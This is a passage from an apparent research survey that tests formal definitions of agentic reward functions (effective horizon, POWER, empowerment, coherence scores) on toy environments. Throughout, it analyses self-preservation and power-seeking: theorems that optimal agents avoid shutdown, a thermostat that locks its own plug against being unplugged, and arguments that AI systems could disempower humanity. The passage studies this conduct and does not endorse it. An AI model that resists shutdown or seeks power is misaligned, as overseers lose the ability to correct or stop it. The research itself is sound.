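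He et al. built a training method on this result. Its single-attempt success rate on competition problems was 8.2 percentage points higher than that of existing methods. But the result behind the method is a problem for the repaired rule, because the rule would count a reward for solving a competition problem as non-agentic, along with the lever, and few people would accept that.

### The effective horizon

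In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested how common this property is. They wanted to explain why standard training algorithms succeed on some tasks and fail on others. They collected 155 deterministic tasks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from a set of procedurally generated games, and 33 grid worlds. They listed every state of every task, sometimes tens of millions, to compute exact values.

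Acting greedily on the random policy's action values was optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks. Under the repaired rule, about two-thirds of the 155 tasks would therefore count as non-agentic, including many that people would probably say require planning. The training algorithm PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of the 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

It would not do so for every task, because greedy choice fails when a modest, certain reward competes with a larger one that takes skill to get. Suppose that going back from cell 0 of the prize corridor ended the run with a consolation reward of 0.5. The prize would still be worth more, at 0.6561, but a random agent that stepped forward could expect only 0.32. An agent that looked only at the next canonical reward would take the consolation, and the canonicalised depth would return to 5. Laidlaw and colleagues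 prove that, for any length of run, there are tasks of this kind in which the agent must look ahead all the way to the end. Both corridors require the same five-step plan, but the repaired rule counts only the one with the consolation reward as agentic, because it detects whether a smaller reward could tempt the agent away from the prize.

The effective horizon combines how far ahead an algorithm must look with how hard it is to estimate values by trial and error. It is defined using an algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions m times, acts randomly after each sequence, and commits to the first action of the sequence with the best average return. With A actions available, the effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. For example, if two actions are available and looking one step ahead takes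 eight trials per action, the effective horizon is 1 + log_2 8 = 4.

An older measure, the effective planning window, is closer to lookahead depth than the effective horizon is, because it counts only how many steps ahead the agent must consider. The two measures differ when rewards come late. If every correct action earns a point but the agent receives all its points at the end, the planning window covers the whole run. The effective horizon stays short because a good first action still raises the average score when the agent acts randomly afterwards. If only one sequence of actions earns anything, the effective horizon is about as long as the run, since random actions almost never produce that sequence.

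The effective horizon was a better predictor than the planning window of how much experience an algorithm would need to learn. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual amounts was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, another common algorithm, compared with 0.69 and 0.58 for the planning window. For PPO, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 31 with the effective horizon and about 110,000 with the planning window.

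The results for reward shaping were more mixed. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds and compared predicted with actual changes in learning speed. The correlations were 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, while those for the planning window were 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN.

A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), added randomness by making the previous action repeat with a probability of 25% at each step. In more than half of the 155 tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. The paper also introduced a learning algorithm that explores only at random and looks at most five steps ahead. It solved 69 tasks, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. It solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved,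 and none that both failed.

The effective horizon is good evidence about what makes a task hard to learn, but it would be a poor definition of agency. At the lever, the two actions differ by 1 in expected return under random behaviour, and the return from a single trial has a standard deviation of about 1. In the room example, the hub is worth 3 more than the off state, with a standard deviation of 4.2 for the hub and none for the off state. The two gaps are almost equal relative to the noise, so a learner would need about the same number of trials to find the right first action in both tasks, although one is labelled "non-agentic" and the other "agentic".

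### Sensitivity to mistakes

Skalse also asked how much an agent loses by sometimes acting at random. A large loss might indicate agency, since one might expect random actions to disrupt a plan more than a reflex. In *Joar questions*, the SPAR participant answers that a disturbance does no harm if it increases curiosity and empowerment, but this condition doesn't depend on the reward function.

The table shows how much value the agent loses if it acts wrongly at the first step and optimally afterwards, and how much it loses if it has an independent one-in-ten chance of acting wrongly at every step. Both losses are percentages of the difference in value between the best and worst policies, so shaping or scaling the reward doesn't change them.

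| Example | One wrong first action | One wrong action in ten | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and shaped corridors | 10% | 9.7% | agentic |
| Key corridor | 19% | 7.6% | agentic |
| Room reward | 100% | 19% | agentic |
| Lever | 10% | 10% | non-agentic |
| Button corridor | 10% | 10% | non-agentic |
| Off reward | 100% | 10% | non-agentic |
| Conveyor | 0% | 0% | non-agentic |
| Thermostat | 10% | 10% | disputed |

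A single wrong action delays the agent by one step in the prize corridor, at the lever and in the button corridor, so it reduces the return by the same fraction, 1 − γ, in all three. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is 1%. Under the room reward and the off reward, a wrong first action loses the entire return because the agent cannot reverse it. This measure therefore captures delay and irreversibility, neither of which requires planning.

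The loss from repeated mistakes differs between the room reward and the off reward, but only because the agent has to make two correct choices to reach the room and one to switch off. This loss is also lower for the key corridor than for the lever. If high losses count as agentic, no cut-off gets more than five of the eight labels right in either column.

The project notes *Implementation* include a score called "one-step recovery", which appears to measure something similar. Shaping the reward in a five-by-five grid changed the score by less than a billionth, so it passed that part of the invariance check. But its normalised value was 0.33 for a chain with dense rewards and about 0.001 for a chain with a reward only at the end. If a high score indicates agency, this ordering is the opposite of what most people would expect.

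### What could still support a planning definition

The repaired rule failed because the random policy's values already contain most of the information that planning would provide. The values of the worst possible policy contain much less of it. If we use those values for canonicalisation, the agent looks k steps ahead and then counts only the reward it would still receive if it acted as badly as possible after that.

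In the prize corridor, this is nothing, since the agent can always turn back. The depth is 5 again, and the shaped corridor now has the same depth because the worst policy's values change along with the potential. The other examples keep their original depths. This version gets all eight labels right and doesn't depend on how the reward function is written. It also handles an empty waiting room before the off state, because an agent that enters the room is certain to end up off.

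The rule classifies all eight examples correctly, but this is less impressive because the reference policy was chosen after seeing the labels, and the rule fails on a new example. In this example, someone might unplug the thermostat. Locking the plug guarantees a return of 5.0 even if the agent never heats the room afterwards, while heating first guarantees only 3.1. The agent therefore needs only one step of lookahead to choose to lock the plug, so the rule classifies the reward as non-agentic even though the optimal agent protects itself. The pessimistic depth measures how many actions in a row the agent has to get right, which seems a reasonable definition of planning but does not cover everything people mean by agency.

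Another option is to measure the depth of the simplest reward function that expresses the same preferences. If simplicity means having few non-zero rewards, the prize corridor's single reward is simpler than the five penalties of its shaped copy, so both get a depth of 5. However, someone has to choose the measure of simplicity. In a language with a short word for "distance from the prize", the shaped version might be equally simple. The most general measure, the length of the shortest program that computes the function, is somewhat less arbitrary, but as the participant notes, no algorithm can calculate it for every function.

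A limit on computation would address the suspicion that shaping with optimal values is a kind of cheating, since somebody had to do the planning to find those values. *Value Function Approximation for Direct Control of Switched Power Converters (2016)* describes the same problem in engineering. A controller with K possible inputs at each of T steps has Kᵀ plans to compare. If it knows the value of every state after τ steps, it has to compare only K^τ, but in general this saves no computation, because finding each of those values takes another K^(T−τ) evaluations. In the prize corridor, an agent that looks five steps ahead compares 32 plans. With the optimal values it compares only two actions, but someone has already evaluated the 16 plans that begin with each action.

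One could therefore require that the reward function be easy to compute, and then ask how much planning remains. This would rule out shaping chess with its optimal values, which nobody can compute in full, but not the shaped corridor, because looking up a reward in a table of ten numbers takes little computation however much work went into making the table. Making the corridor longer wouldn't help, since the optimal value of a cell n steps from the prize is given by a short formula, 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. A limit on computation has an effect only in environments too complicated for such shortcuts. Those are usually too large to solve by hand, so small examples could no longer show whether the definition works.

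## Definitions based on instrumental goals and control

A thermostat that locks its own plug protects itself without planning far ahead. A definition of agency could therefore leave out planning and depend on whether the reward gives an agent reasons to preserve its future options. Staying in operation, acquiring resources and gathering information all let an agent do more later, so a single measure of how much an agent can do from a given state might cover several instrumental goals.

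### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, which they write as POWER, applies to a state s:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The expectation E averages over randomly drawn reward functions R, each of which assigns a number to every state. V* is the most reward an agent could collect from s under that reward function. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1. POWER is therefore roughly the reward per step that an agent could expect if it learned its goal only on arriving in s and then pursued it perfectly.

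The off-switch environment, in which an agent goes to a permanent off state or to a hub with three permanent rooms, is easy to work out. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the first few steps stop mattering and only the agent's final destination counts. The highest of n such numbers is n/(n + 1) on average, which gives:

| State | Permanent states within reach | POWER |
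|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4/5 |
| Hub | 3 | 3/4 |
| Off, or any room | 1 | 1/2 |

Moving to the hub first is better for three-quarters of reward functions, because three of the four permanent states lie beyond it and each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward.

An action that leads to higher POWER can be suboptimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. This is possible because POWER is an average, so large gains for a few goals can outweigh small losses for many.

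### A rule for reward functions

POWER describes states, so classifying reward functions with it requires a rule. A natural one is to call a reward function agentic if its optimal policy prefers a next state of higher POWER at least once and never prefers one of lower POWER. This rule passes the invariance check because it uses only the optimal policy and POWER, which depends on randomly drawn rewards, not on the reward function being tested.

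The table shows the rule's results for the nine examples in the limit as γ approaches 1, with the end of a run modeled as a permanent state that has its own random reward.

| Example | What the optimal policy prefers | Verdict | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room reward | hub (0.75) to off (0.5) | agentic | agentic |
| Off reward | off (0.5) to hub (0.75) | non-agentic | non-agentic |
| Lever | no difference in POWER | non-agentic | non-agentic |
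| Conveyor | no difference in POWER | non-agentic | non-agentic |
| Prize corridor | cell 5 (0.5) to cell 3 (0.78) | non-agentic | agentic |
| Shaped corridor | cell 5 (0.5) to cell 3 (0.78) | non-agentic | agentic |
| Key corridor | getting the key (0.74) to cell 2 without it (0.81) | non-agentic | agentic |
| Button corridor | cell 3 (0.78) to cell 5 (0.5) | agentic | non-agentic |
| Thermostat | no difference in POWER | non-agentic | disputed |

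The rule gets four of the eight undisputed labels right, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

In the corridor, cells 0 to 4 all have the same POWER because an agent in any of them can reach all the others. It can stay in cell 0, pace between two neighbouring cells or settle in cell 5, and the best of these options averages 0.78. Once it enters cell 5, it has no choices left and its POWER falls to 0.5. The optimal policy enters cell 5 in the prize corridor but stays out of it in the button corridor, so the rule gets both wrong.

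The error on the button corridor arises in cell 4, which an optimal agent starting in cell 0 never visits. If the rule applied only to the states the agent visits, it would get five labels right. The verdicts would stay the same if the rule allowed the policy to prefer lower POWER in some states, as long as it preferred higher POWER at least once.

### Reaching a goal spends options

The other three errors all occur because an agent that wants to end up at a particular destination has to give up the others to get there. Similarly, most people who save money intend to spend it eventually.

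In this limit, it is also true that no action can make the expected POWER of the next state higher than the POWER of the current one, although a chance transition may lead to a state with higher POWER. If an agent can get from A to B, then from A it can reach everything it could reach from B, and perhaps more. An agent "seeking" POWER is therefore only trying to lose as little of it as possible.

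In the key corridor, fetching the key lowers the agent's POWER from 0.81 to 0.74, even though it is the clearest instrumental goal among the nine examples. POWER falls because the agent can't put the key down and so can never return to a state without it. If it could put the key down, fetching it would leave POWER unchanged rather than raise it, because POWER already counts whatever the agent could acquire later.

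The rule even fails on the thermostat whose plug someone might pull. Locking the plug leads to a POWER of 0.58, while heating without locking leads to an expected POWER of 0.68. The unlocked thermostat scores higher because some randomly drawn goals reward a permanently cold room, and locking the plug prevents that. The agent that wants comfort locks the plug anyway, so the rule counts its self-protection as a loss of power and classifies the reward as non-agentic.

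### Discounting and the choice of rewards

With a smaller γ, nearby states count for more. *Summary of the sequence*, part of an online series on POWER, therefore describes POWER as the instrumental value of a state to an agent with a given planning horizon. At every γ, the hub's POWER is 3/4 and the off state's is 1/2, but the start's POWER falls from 0.8 in the limit as γ approaches 1 to 0.78 at γ = 0.9, and approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 0. Below about γ = 0.75, going to the hub raises the agent's POWER. The share of reward functions that favour the hub is 1/2 + γ/4, so it falls from 75% in the same limit to 72.5% at γ = 0.9.

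A smaller γ hardly improves the verdicts, however. The state where a run ends has a POWER of 1/2 at every γ, and any state that still offers a real choice has a higher POWER. The rule therefore still misclassifies the prize, shaped and key corridors. Only the verdict on the button corridor could change, because cells 0 to 4 need not tie when γ is smaller. The rule can therefore get at most five labels right at any γ.

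The distribution of reward functions matters more. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the hub has at least as much POWER as the off state. For example, if each state has a 1% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise gets 0, the limits are about 0.039 for the start, 0.030 for the hub and 0.010 for the off state. But if every randomly drawn reward function gave 1 to the off state and 0 to all other states, the off state would have a POWER of 1 and the hub 0. Under the rule, the off reward would then count as agentic and the room reward as non-agentic.

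Turner and colleagues respond to this by shuffling the rewards among the states and counting how many shuffles favour each state. A reward of 1 can be placed on any of the four permanent states, and three of these placements favour the hub. They prove that if the options at one state contain a relabelled copy of the options at another, then at least as many shuffles give the first state more POWER as give it less. This holds for every distribution with bounded rewards. They also prove that in many environments with a shutdown state, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions if the agent maximises its average reward per step.

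To decide whether one particular reward function is agentic, however, one still has to choose a distribution.

### Objections to power-seeking theorems

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises five challenges to results of this kind, aimed mainly at the argument that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity. One complaint is that the theorems instead establish that agents tend to preserve options or avoid shutdown. Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent could want POWER to save whales or drink green tea. This matters for the argument about catastrophe but not for a definition of agency, since an agent that wants POWER for these ends still keeps its options open.

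*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* raises an objection that is more damaging here. It replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state could stand for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

In the off-switch environment, Dreamland needs only four states for its POWER to exceed the hub's, at 4/5 compared with 3/4. The rule now classifies the room reward as non-agentic and a reward of 1 per step in Dreamland as agentic. Both classifications are reversed, although the only change is the number of states used to represent being switched off.

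Thorstad presents defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. Either most agents really would go to Dreamland, and there is a simple way to keep them harmless, or a sophisticated agent would value all of its states about equally, and we learn little about shutdown by counting states. The second answer seems right to me as an ordinary judgement about goals, but it requires changing the distribution.

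If all four Dreamland states must share one reward, the POWER of going there falls to 1/2 and the rule gives its original classifications again. But if the three rooms are also alike and must share a reward, the hub's POWER falls to 1/2 too, and the rule no longer classifies the room reward as agentic. So whoever computes POWER must first decide which differences between states matter.

Thorstad also calls shuffled rewards "motivationally inert". An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down because it acts on the values it has, even though most ways of shuffling those values would favour staying on. The rule avoids part of this objection because it uses the optimal policy for the reward being tested. But it still evaluates that policy by what agents with other goals would want, which is why it counted locking the plug as a loss.

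One could instead draw reward functions that resemble the one being tested. But if one used only that reward function, the off state would have the highest POWER for an agent that wants to be off, and the off reward would count as agentic. Tarsney quotes a related warning from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's own ends effectively and without cost, then it is a tautology that power is useful. A compromise would be to draw from the reward functions that designers are likely to write. This would meet Thorstad's complaint that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, but whether a reward function counts as agentic could then change whenever designers' habits changed.

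Tarsney offers a partial defence of the link between power and instrumental goals that doesn't rely on averages. He defines an agent as having more power in one position than in another if it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could from the other position, and at least one more. An agent with a randomly generated goal is then strictly more likely to choose the more powerful position. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because an agent that survives can typically still do nothing.

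The hub does not qualify, because an agent there can no longer reach the off state. The hub has more power only if the off state can be relabelled as a room, and for comparisons that rely on relabelling, Tarsney proves only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one. Adding an exit from the hub to the off state would make relabelling unnecessary.

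Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents without further assumptions about their goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and gets each of the others with probability 1/6. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the rest prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. A definition based on power must therefore either leave some pairs of positions unranked or favour one kind of goal over another.

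POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you choose the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be strange to say that you have the power to win. They define a second version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows. This is more realistic for a system, but a reward function doesn't specify how skilled the agent is, so a definition using this version would also have to choose a skill level.

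### Empowerment

Empowerment measures control without using goals at all. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. Their idea was to treat an agent's actions as messages and its later states as the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's actions could carry about where it will be n steps later:

empowerment = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

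Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, Sₜ₊ₙ is the state after them, and I is the mutual information between the two, the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) stresses that the policy that achieves this maximum is used only to score a state, not to predict what anyone will do.

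If nothing is random, n-step empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after n steps. An agent in cell 0 of the prize corridor can be in either of two cells after one step, which gives 1 bit, and in any of six after five steps, which gives 2.6 bits. The starting states of the off-switch environment and the key corridor also have a one-step empowerment of 1 bit. The thermostat has 0.32 bits, because not heating still leaves the room comfortable half the time, so it is hard to infer the action from the result. The lever and the conveyor have zero empowerment.

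*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) uses this idea to define agency as making a difference, which requires at least two available policies and a channel with capacity above zero from those policies to later states. The paper checks that a system with only one possible action scores zero at horizons of one, two and three steps, because the system has no control over how its state changes. The conveyor is similar because its two actions have the same effect.

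The rule that calls a reward function agentic whenever the start state has positive empowerment gets six of the eight labels right, two more than the rule based on POWER. No definition based only on empowerment can do better, because empowerment depends only on the transitions. Any such definition must classify the prize, shaped and button corridors the same way, and must also classify the room and off rewards the same way. Each of these two groups contains both agentic and non-agentic examples, so the definition gets at least one label wrong in each.

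Even the correct verdict on the lever depends on what the state records. If the state recorded whether the agent had just pulled the lever, the agent could choose between two next states and would have 1 bit of empowerment. The lever would then count as agentic, although the rewards for pulling and waiting and the agent's reasons for choosing between them would be the same.

Turner and colleagues give two further reasons to prefer POWER to empowerment. First, empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of n and ignores the discount factor. In one of their small environments, its value keeps alternating as n switches between odd and even. Second, empowerment considers only the state after n steps, so an agent that can choose an intermediate state and a final state separately may get the same score as one whose first choice fixes both. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic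 Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* avoids the second problem by measuring information about the whole path and letting the agent react to what happens along the way. The resulting measure still does not depend on the reward.

A definition based on empowerment could take reward into account through the agent's behaviour. *Active Inference* (2026) observes that once an agent starts to optimise an objective, it has fewer ways of acting, and its empowerment shrinks. But restricting the agent to optimal actions leaves it with no empowerment in any of the eight undisputed examples. In seven of them, an optimal agent has only one course of action, and in the conveyor example every course of action leads to the same place. The definition would therefore classify all eight as non-agentic. Another option is to replace POWER with one-step empowerment in the earlier rule, so that a policy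 is agentic if it moves towards states with more empowerment. This classifies all eight examples the same way as POWER does, with the same four errors.

### Curiosity and empowerment together

Kapelko defines an ideal agent whose objective is a weighted sum of a curiosity term, an empowerment term and a term for any mesa-optimisers (parts of a trained system that have come to pursue their own objectives). A reward function counts as more agentic the closer it is to this objective, as measured by STARC.

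*Metric of agency*, a set of notes on the same formula, explains that the definition uses a distance because the first condition considered would exclude almost nothing. That condition would count a function as agentic if it had curiosity or empowerment as a component, but one can build almost any function out of such components.

Kapelko mislabels the curiosity term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an agent's predictions q are from the true probabilities p. The formula given, −Σ p log q, is the cross-entropy, as *Joar questions* correctly calls it. Cross-entropy also counts the randomness of the outcomes themselves, so the two are equal only when outcomes are certain. For an unheated room, a thermostat with a perfect model has a divergence of 0 but a cross-entropy of 1 bit, because it still can't predict a coin toss. An agent that sought out high cross-entropy would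 stay curious about that coin toss forever, even though it had nothing left to learn.

The formula also has a sign problem. The paper describes agency as arising in a system that *minimises* the weighted sum, but that sum includes empowerment, which is the agent's channel capacity. With a positive weight on empowerment, minimising the sum favours giving up control. The weight has to be negative for the formula to match the description.

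Kapelko supports the definition with a table that assigns six instrumental goals to curiosity, empowerment or both. For example, resource acquisition is assigned to empowerment and self-preservation to both. Kapelko does not derive these matches, and acknowledges that the definition has "rather weak formal grounds" and that no precise list of instrumental goals exists. The key corridor is a counterexample to the entry on resources. After fetching the key, the agent can be in any of four states five steps later, compared with seven if it goes to cell 2 first. Acquiring the resource therefore lowers its five-step empowerment from 2.8 bits to 2.

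Applying the definition to the nine examples requires turning the ideal objective into a reward function. If the agent has a perfect model and no mesa-optimisers, and the environment has no randomness, curiosity is zero and the ideal agent earns the one-step empowerment of each state it enters. In the off-switch environment, this rewards going to the hub. The room reward is at a distance of 1.02 from this ideal and the off reward at 1.41 (with a random policy for canonicalisation), so the definition ranks them correctly.

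The results for the corridor are badly wrong. Every cell except cell 5 has 1 bit of empowerment, so the ideal agent earns 1 per step while it stays out of cell 5. If it enters on step t, its return is 10 − 10 × 0.9ᵗ⁻¹. The return in the prize corridor is 0.9ᵗ⁻¹, so an agent there has exactly the opposite preferences to the ideal agent. With the same random policy for canonicalisation, the prize and shaped corridors are therefore 1.59 from the ideal, while the button corridor is only 0.45 from it. An agent in the key corridor also has exactly the opposite preferences to the ideal agent, for the same reason.

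On the conveyor, empowerment is zero everywhere, so the ideal agent values all policies equally. The conveyor's own reward function also gives them all the same value. Its distance from the ideal is therefore 0, so the definition counts the conveyor as a perfect example of agency.

The conveyor and the prize corridor have the same reward function, so these results also show that the measure depends on the environment, contrary to the aim in *Joar questions*. *Metric of agency* suggests that canonicalisation makes it possible to ignore the environment's dynamics, but its formula averages over the next states those dynamics produce. In *Implementation*, the empowerment score was 0.50 for all four chains and 0.74 for all three grids, whatever the reward. Measuring the distance to an ideal makes the definition sensitive to the reward, but the ideal still comes from the environment.

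## Definitions that ask whether behaviour is best explained by a goal

Another approach is to test whether behaviour is best explained by pursuit of a goal. These definitions apply to policies, so a reward function gets the score of its optimal policy. This guarantees that they pass the invariance check. The drawback is that the prize and a penalty for each step back get the same score, because both make it optimal to always go forward in the corridor.

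### The twitching robot

A more basic difficulty is that every policy is optimal for some reward function. A constant reward of 0 makes all policies optimal, and a penalty of 1 for each action that departs from a chosen policy makes that policy the only optimal one.

Rohin Shah describes a robot that only twitches. It perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. Shah used this example to challenge an argument that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. The argument starts from theorems showing that others can exploit an agent's inconsistent choices unless it acts as if it maximised some expected utility. The twitching robot also meets that condition, so meeting it doesn't by itself show that a system has goals in any interesting sense. Grace (2021) defends a version of the argument against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

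The difference matters for safety. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might protect itself from damage or collect spare parts. A robot whose motors follow a random number generator would do neither, although one can also describe it as maximising a utility function.

Shah accepts that the argument works if one assumes that the agent cares about something, and that it is probably something simple. A definition therefore needs a way to discount contrived goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* explains that Vanessa Kosoy's definition compares a utility function with the simplest policy that does at least as well by it as the agent does. The agent scores highly if some utility function is much simpler than that policy. The score is the difference in their complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes each. The twitching robot scores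 about 0, because describing its utility function takes as long as describing its twitches.

No algorithm can compute this score in general, but it is easy to guess for the prize corridor. "Always go forward" is a very short program, so a goal can hardly be much simpler. The score would therefore be close to zero, although the example is labelled "agentic".

### Random rewards and random policies

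Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, propose a definition that is easier to compute. It compares two ways of producing a policy. The first draws a reward for every transition at random, between −1 and 1, and then picks an optimal policy for those rewards. The second picks a policy at random, without any rewards. The score of a policy π is

C(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random policy).

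A high score means the policy is optimal for an unusually large share of reward functions. If both methods were equally likely beforehand, the probability that π came from random rewards is C / (1 + C).

The off-switch environment has six deterministic policies, because the agent has two choices at the start and three in the hub. Policy sampling gives each a probability of 1/6. Under reward sampling, in the limit as γ approaches 1, only the rewards in the four permanent states matter, and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. A policy that goes to the hub and then to a particular room is therefore optimal with probability 1/4. The off state also has a 1/4 chance of having the highest reward, but three policies lead to it, differing only in what they would do in the hub, so each gets 1/12.

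Each policy that goes to the hub therefore scores 1.5 and has a 0.6 probability of having come from random rewards. Each policy that switches off scores 0.5, and its probability is 1/3. If a reward function counts as agentic when its optimal policy scores above 1, the room reward is agentic and the off reward is not, which matches their labels. At the lever, both actions are equally likely under either method, so the score is 1, which counts as non-agentic.

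The corridor has 2⁵ = 32 policies. If the end of the run counts as a permanent state with its own random reward, always going forward is optimal when that reward exceeds what the agent could earn per step by staying in cell 0 or by pacing between two neighbouring cells. This happens in 23.8% of draws, which gives a score of 0.238 × 32 = 7.6. Always going back is optimal when staying in cell 0 earns more per step than the alternatives. Staying there also depends on a single random reward, so the probability and score are the same. The button corridor is therefore agentic under this definition.

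This error is hard to avoid when a definition depends only on the policy. A reward of 1 for each step that ends in cell 0 also makes it optimal to always go back, and many people would say that an agent far from cell 0 has to plan to earn that reward. In the button corridor, an agent can find the best action by looking only at the next reward, yet the policy scores 7.6. This contradicts an argument in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, described there as "loose", that short-sighted policies tend to score low.

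The discount factor does affect the scores, however. With γ = 0, the agent ignores later rewards, and every policy in the nine examples scores exactly 1 because each action in a state is equally likely to have the highest immediate reward.

### The choice of random rewards

Readers of the post by Xu, Ngo and Soto objected that a reward at every step can justify any policy. One argued that, for long-term goals, we should ask whether a policy makes sense when rewards come only much later. Suppose an agent moves from A to B when it could have stayed in A, and from B back to A when it could have stayed in B. The first choice implies that B has a higher value than A, and the second implies the opposite, so no assignment of values to the two states explains both choices unless the moves themselves are rewarded. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) works in a similar setting,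 where the agent values only the state it is in at some final time.

A policy can fail this test by going round in circles, but no route in the off-switch environment leads back to an earlier state, so all six policies pass.

Another suggestion in the same discussion was to give rewards only to terminal states, which changes the results for the corridor. In half of the draws, cell 5 has a positive reward, and always going forward is the only optimal policy. In the other half, the agent just has to avoid cell 5. Any policy that goes back from cell 4 does this, so 16 policies tie. Always going forward now scores 1/2 × 32 = 16, and always going back scores 1/2 × 1/16 × 32 = 1.

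The table gives both versions of the score in the limit as γ approaches 1. The second version rewards only states that the agent can never leave, including the end of a run.

| Example | Score, all transitions rewarded | Score, only permanent states rewarded | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key corridor | 12.8 | 32 | agentic |
| Prize and shaped corridors | 7.6 | 16 | agentic |
| Room reward | 1.5 | 1.5 | agentic |
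| Button corridor | 7.6 | 1 | non-agentic |
| Lever | 1 | 1 | non-agentic |
| Conveyor | 1 | 1 | non-agentic |
| Off reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | non-agentic |
| Thermostat | 1.2 | 1 | disputed |

With a cut-off of 1, the original version gets seven of the eight undisputed labels right and the revised version gets all eight. Both also give the desired label for the thermostat whose plug someone might pull. Locking the plug and then heating scores about 7 in the original version and 4.5 in the revised one, so both call the reward agentic.

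However, a small change to the corridor makes the revised version fail. Suppose entering cell 5 returns the agent to cell 0 instead of ending the run. The agent still needs a five-step plan to earn each prize, but the environment no longer has any permanent states, so every policy scores 1 and the prize counts as non-agentic. Rewarding only self-loops, actions that leave the agent where it is, gives a different result in the corridor from rewarding only terminal states, although the reader who suggested terminal rewards thought the two rules were equivalent. Going back in cell 0 is a self-loop, so "always forward" and "always back" both score 12, and the original error returns.

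Like POWER, both versions in the table also have the weakness that their results depend on how finely the states are divided. If switching off led to a choice among four permanent off states instead of one, the room reward would score 0.86 and the off reward 1.14, which would reverse the verdicts.

### Experiments with classifiers

Listing every policy is impossible in larger environments, so Xu, Ngo and Soto estimated the score with a classifier. They generated policies by both methods and trained the classifier to tell which method had produced each one. They then converted its estimated probability p into a score of p / (1 − p).

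Their first experiment used 10,000 random environments, each with ten states and four actions. In each state, at least one action left the agent where it was. The number of transitions with rewards was chosen at random to favour simpler reward functions. The classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network, received either the policy and the transitions or a few summary features, such as how soon the policy enters a loop. Neither set of inputs included the rewards.

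The most informative feature was whether the policy keeps the agent in one state. The number of states directly reachable from those the policy visits ranked second, and the distance to a loop ranked third. Optimal policies had fewer self-loops and kept more states within reach. Combining features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did no better than the logistic regression.

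These results show that optimal policies differ from random ones in ways that resemble keeping options open. The classifier was trained to recognise how a policy was made, so the results do not show that the score measures agency. Low accuracy would not show that the definition had failed, either. In the off-switch environment, both methods can produce all six policies, so even the best possible classifier would be right only 62.5% of the time.

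Two variations failed. In the first, the classifiers could not distinguish policies optimised for sparse rewards from policies optimised for rewards on every transition. In the second, the transitions were random, without guaranteed self-loops, and the optimal policies for 10,000 random reward functions were spread almost evenly, with the most common policy appearing one to three times. If those environments also had ten states and four actions, there were about a million possible policies, so 10,000 draws could have revealed only a strong preference for a few of them.

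Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera extended the method in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They used Taxi, a standard environment with 500 states and six actions, in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and drop them at the right place. They trained 50 policies on random rewards for every state and 50 on random rewards for only 1% of states. They then trained an ensemble of 40 neural networks to tell the two groups apart. The best networks had a loss below 0.2, but they admitted any network with a loss below 0.6 to the ensemble. Answering "50%" every time gives a loss of 0.69, so some members may have been little better than guessing.

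The harder part was to check the classifiers on policies that people would intuitively call coherent or incoherent:

| Test policies | Expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Taxi's normal reward | coherent, somewhat sparse | rated like policies trained on rewards in every state |
| Chosen by a search that looks ahead, starting from the trained policies | more coherent | about the same, with less confidence |
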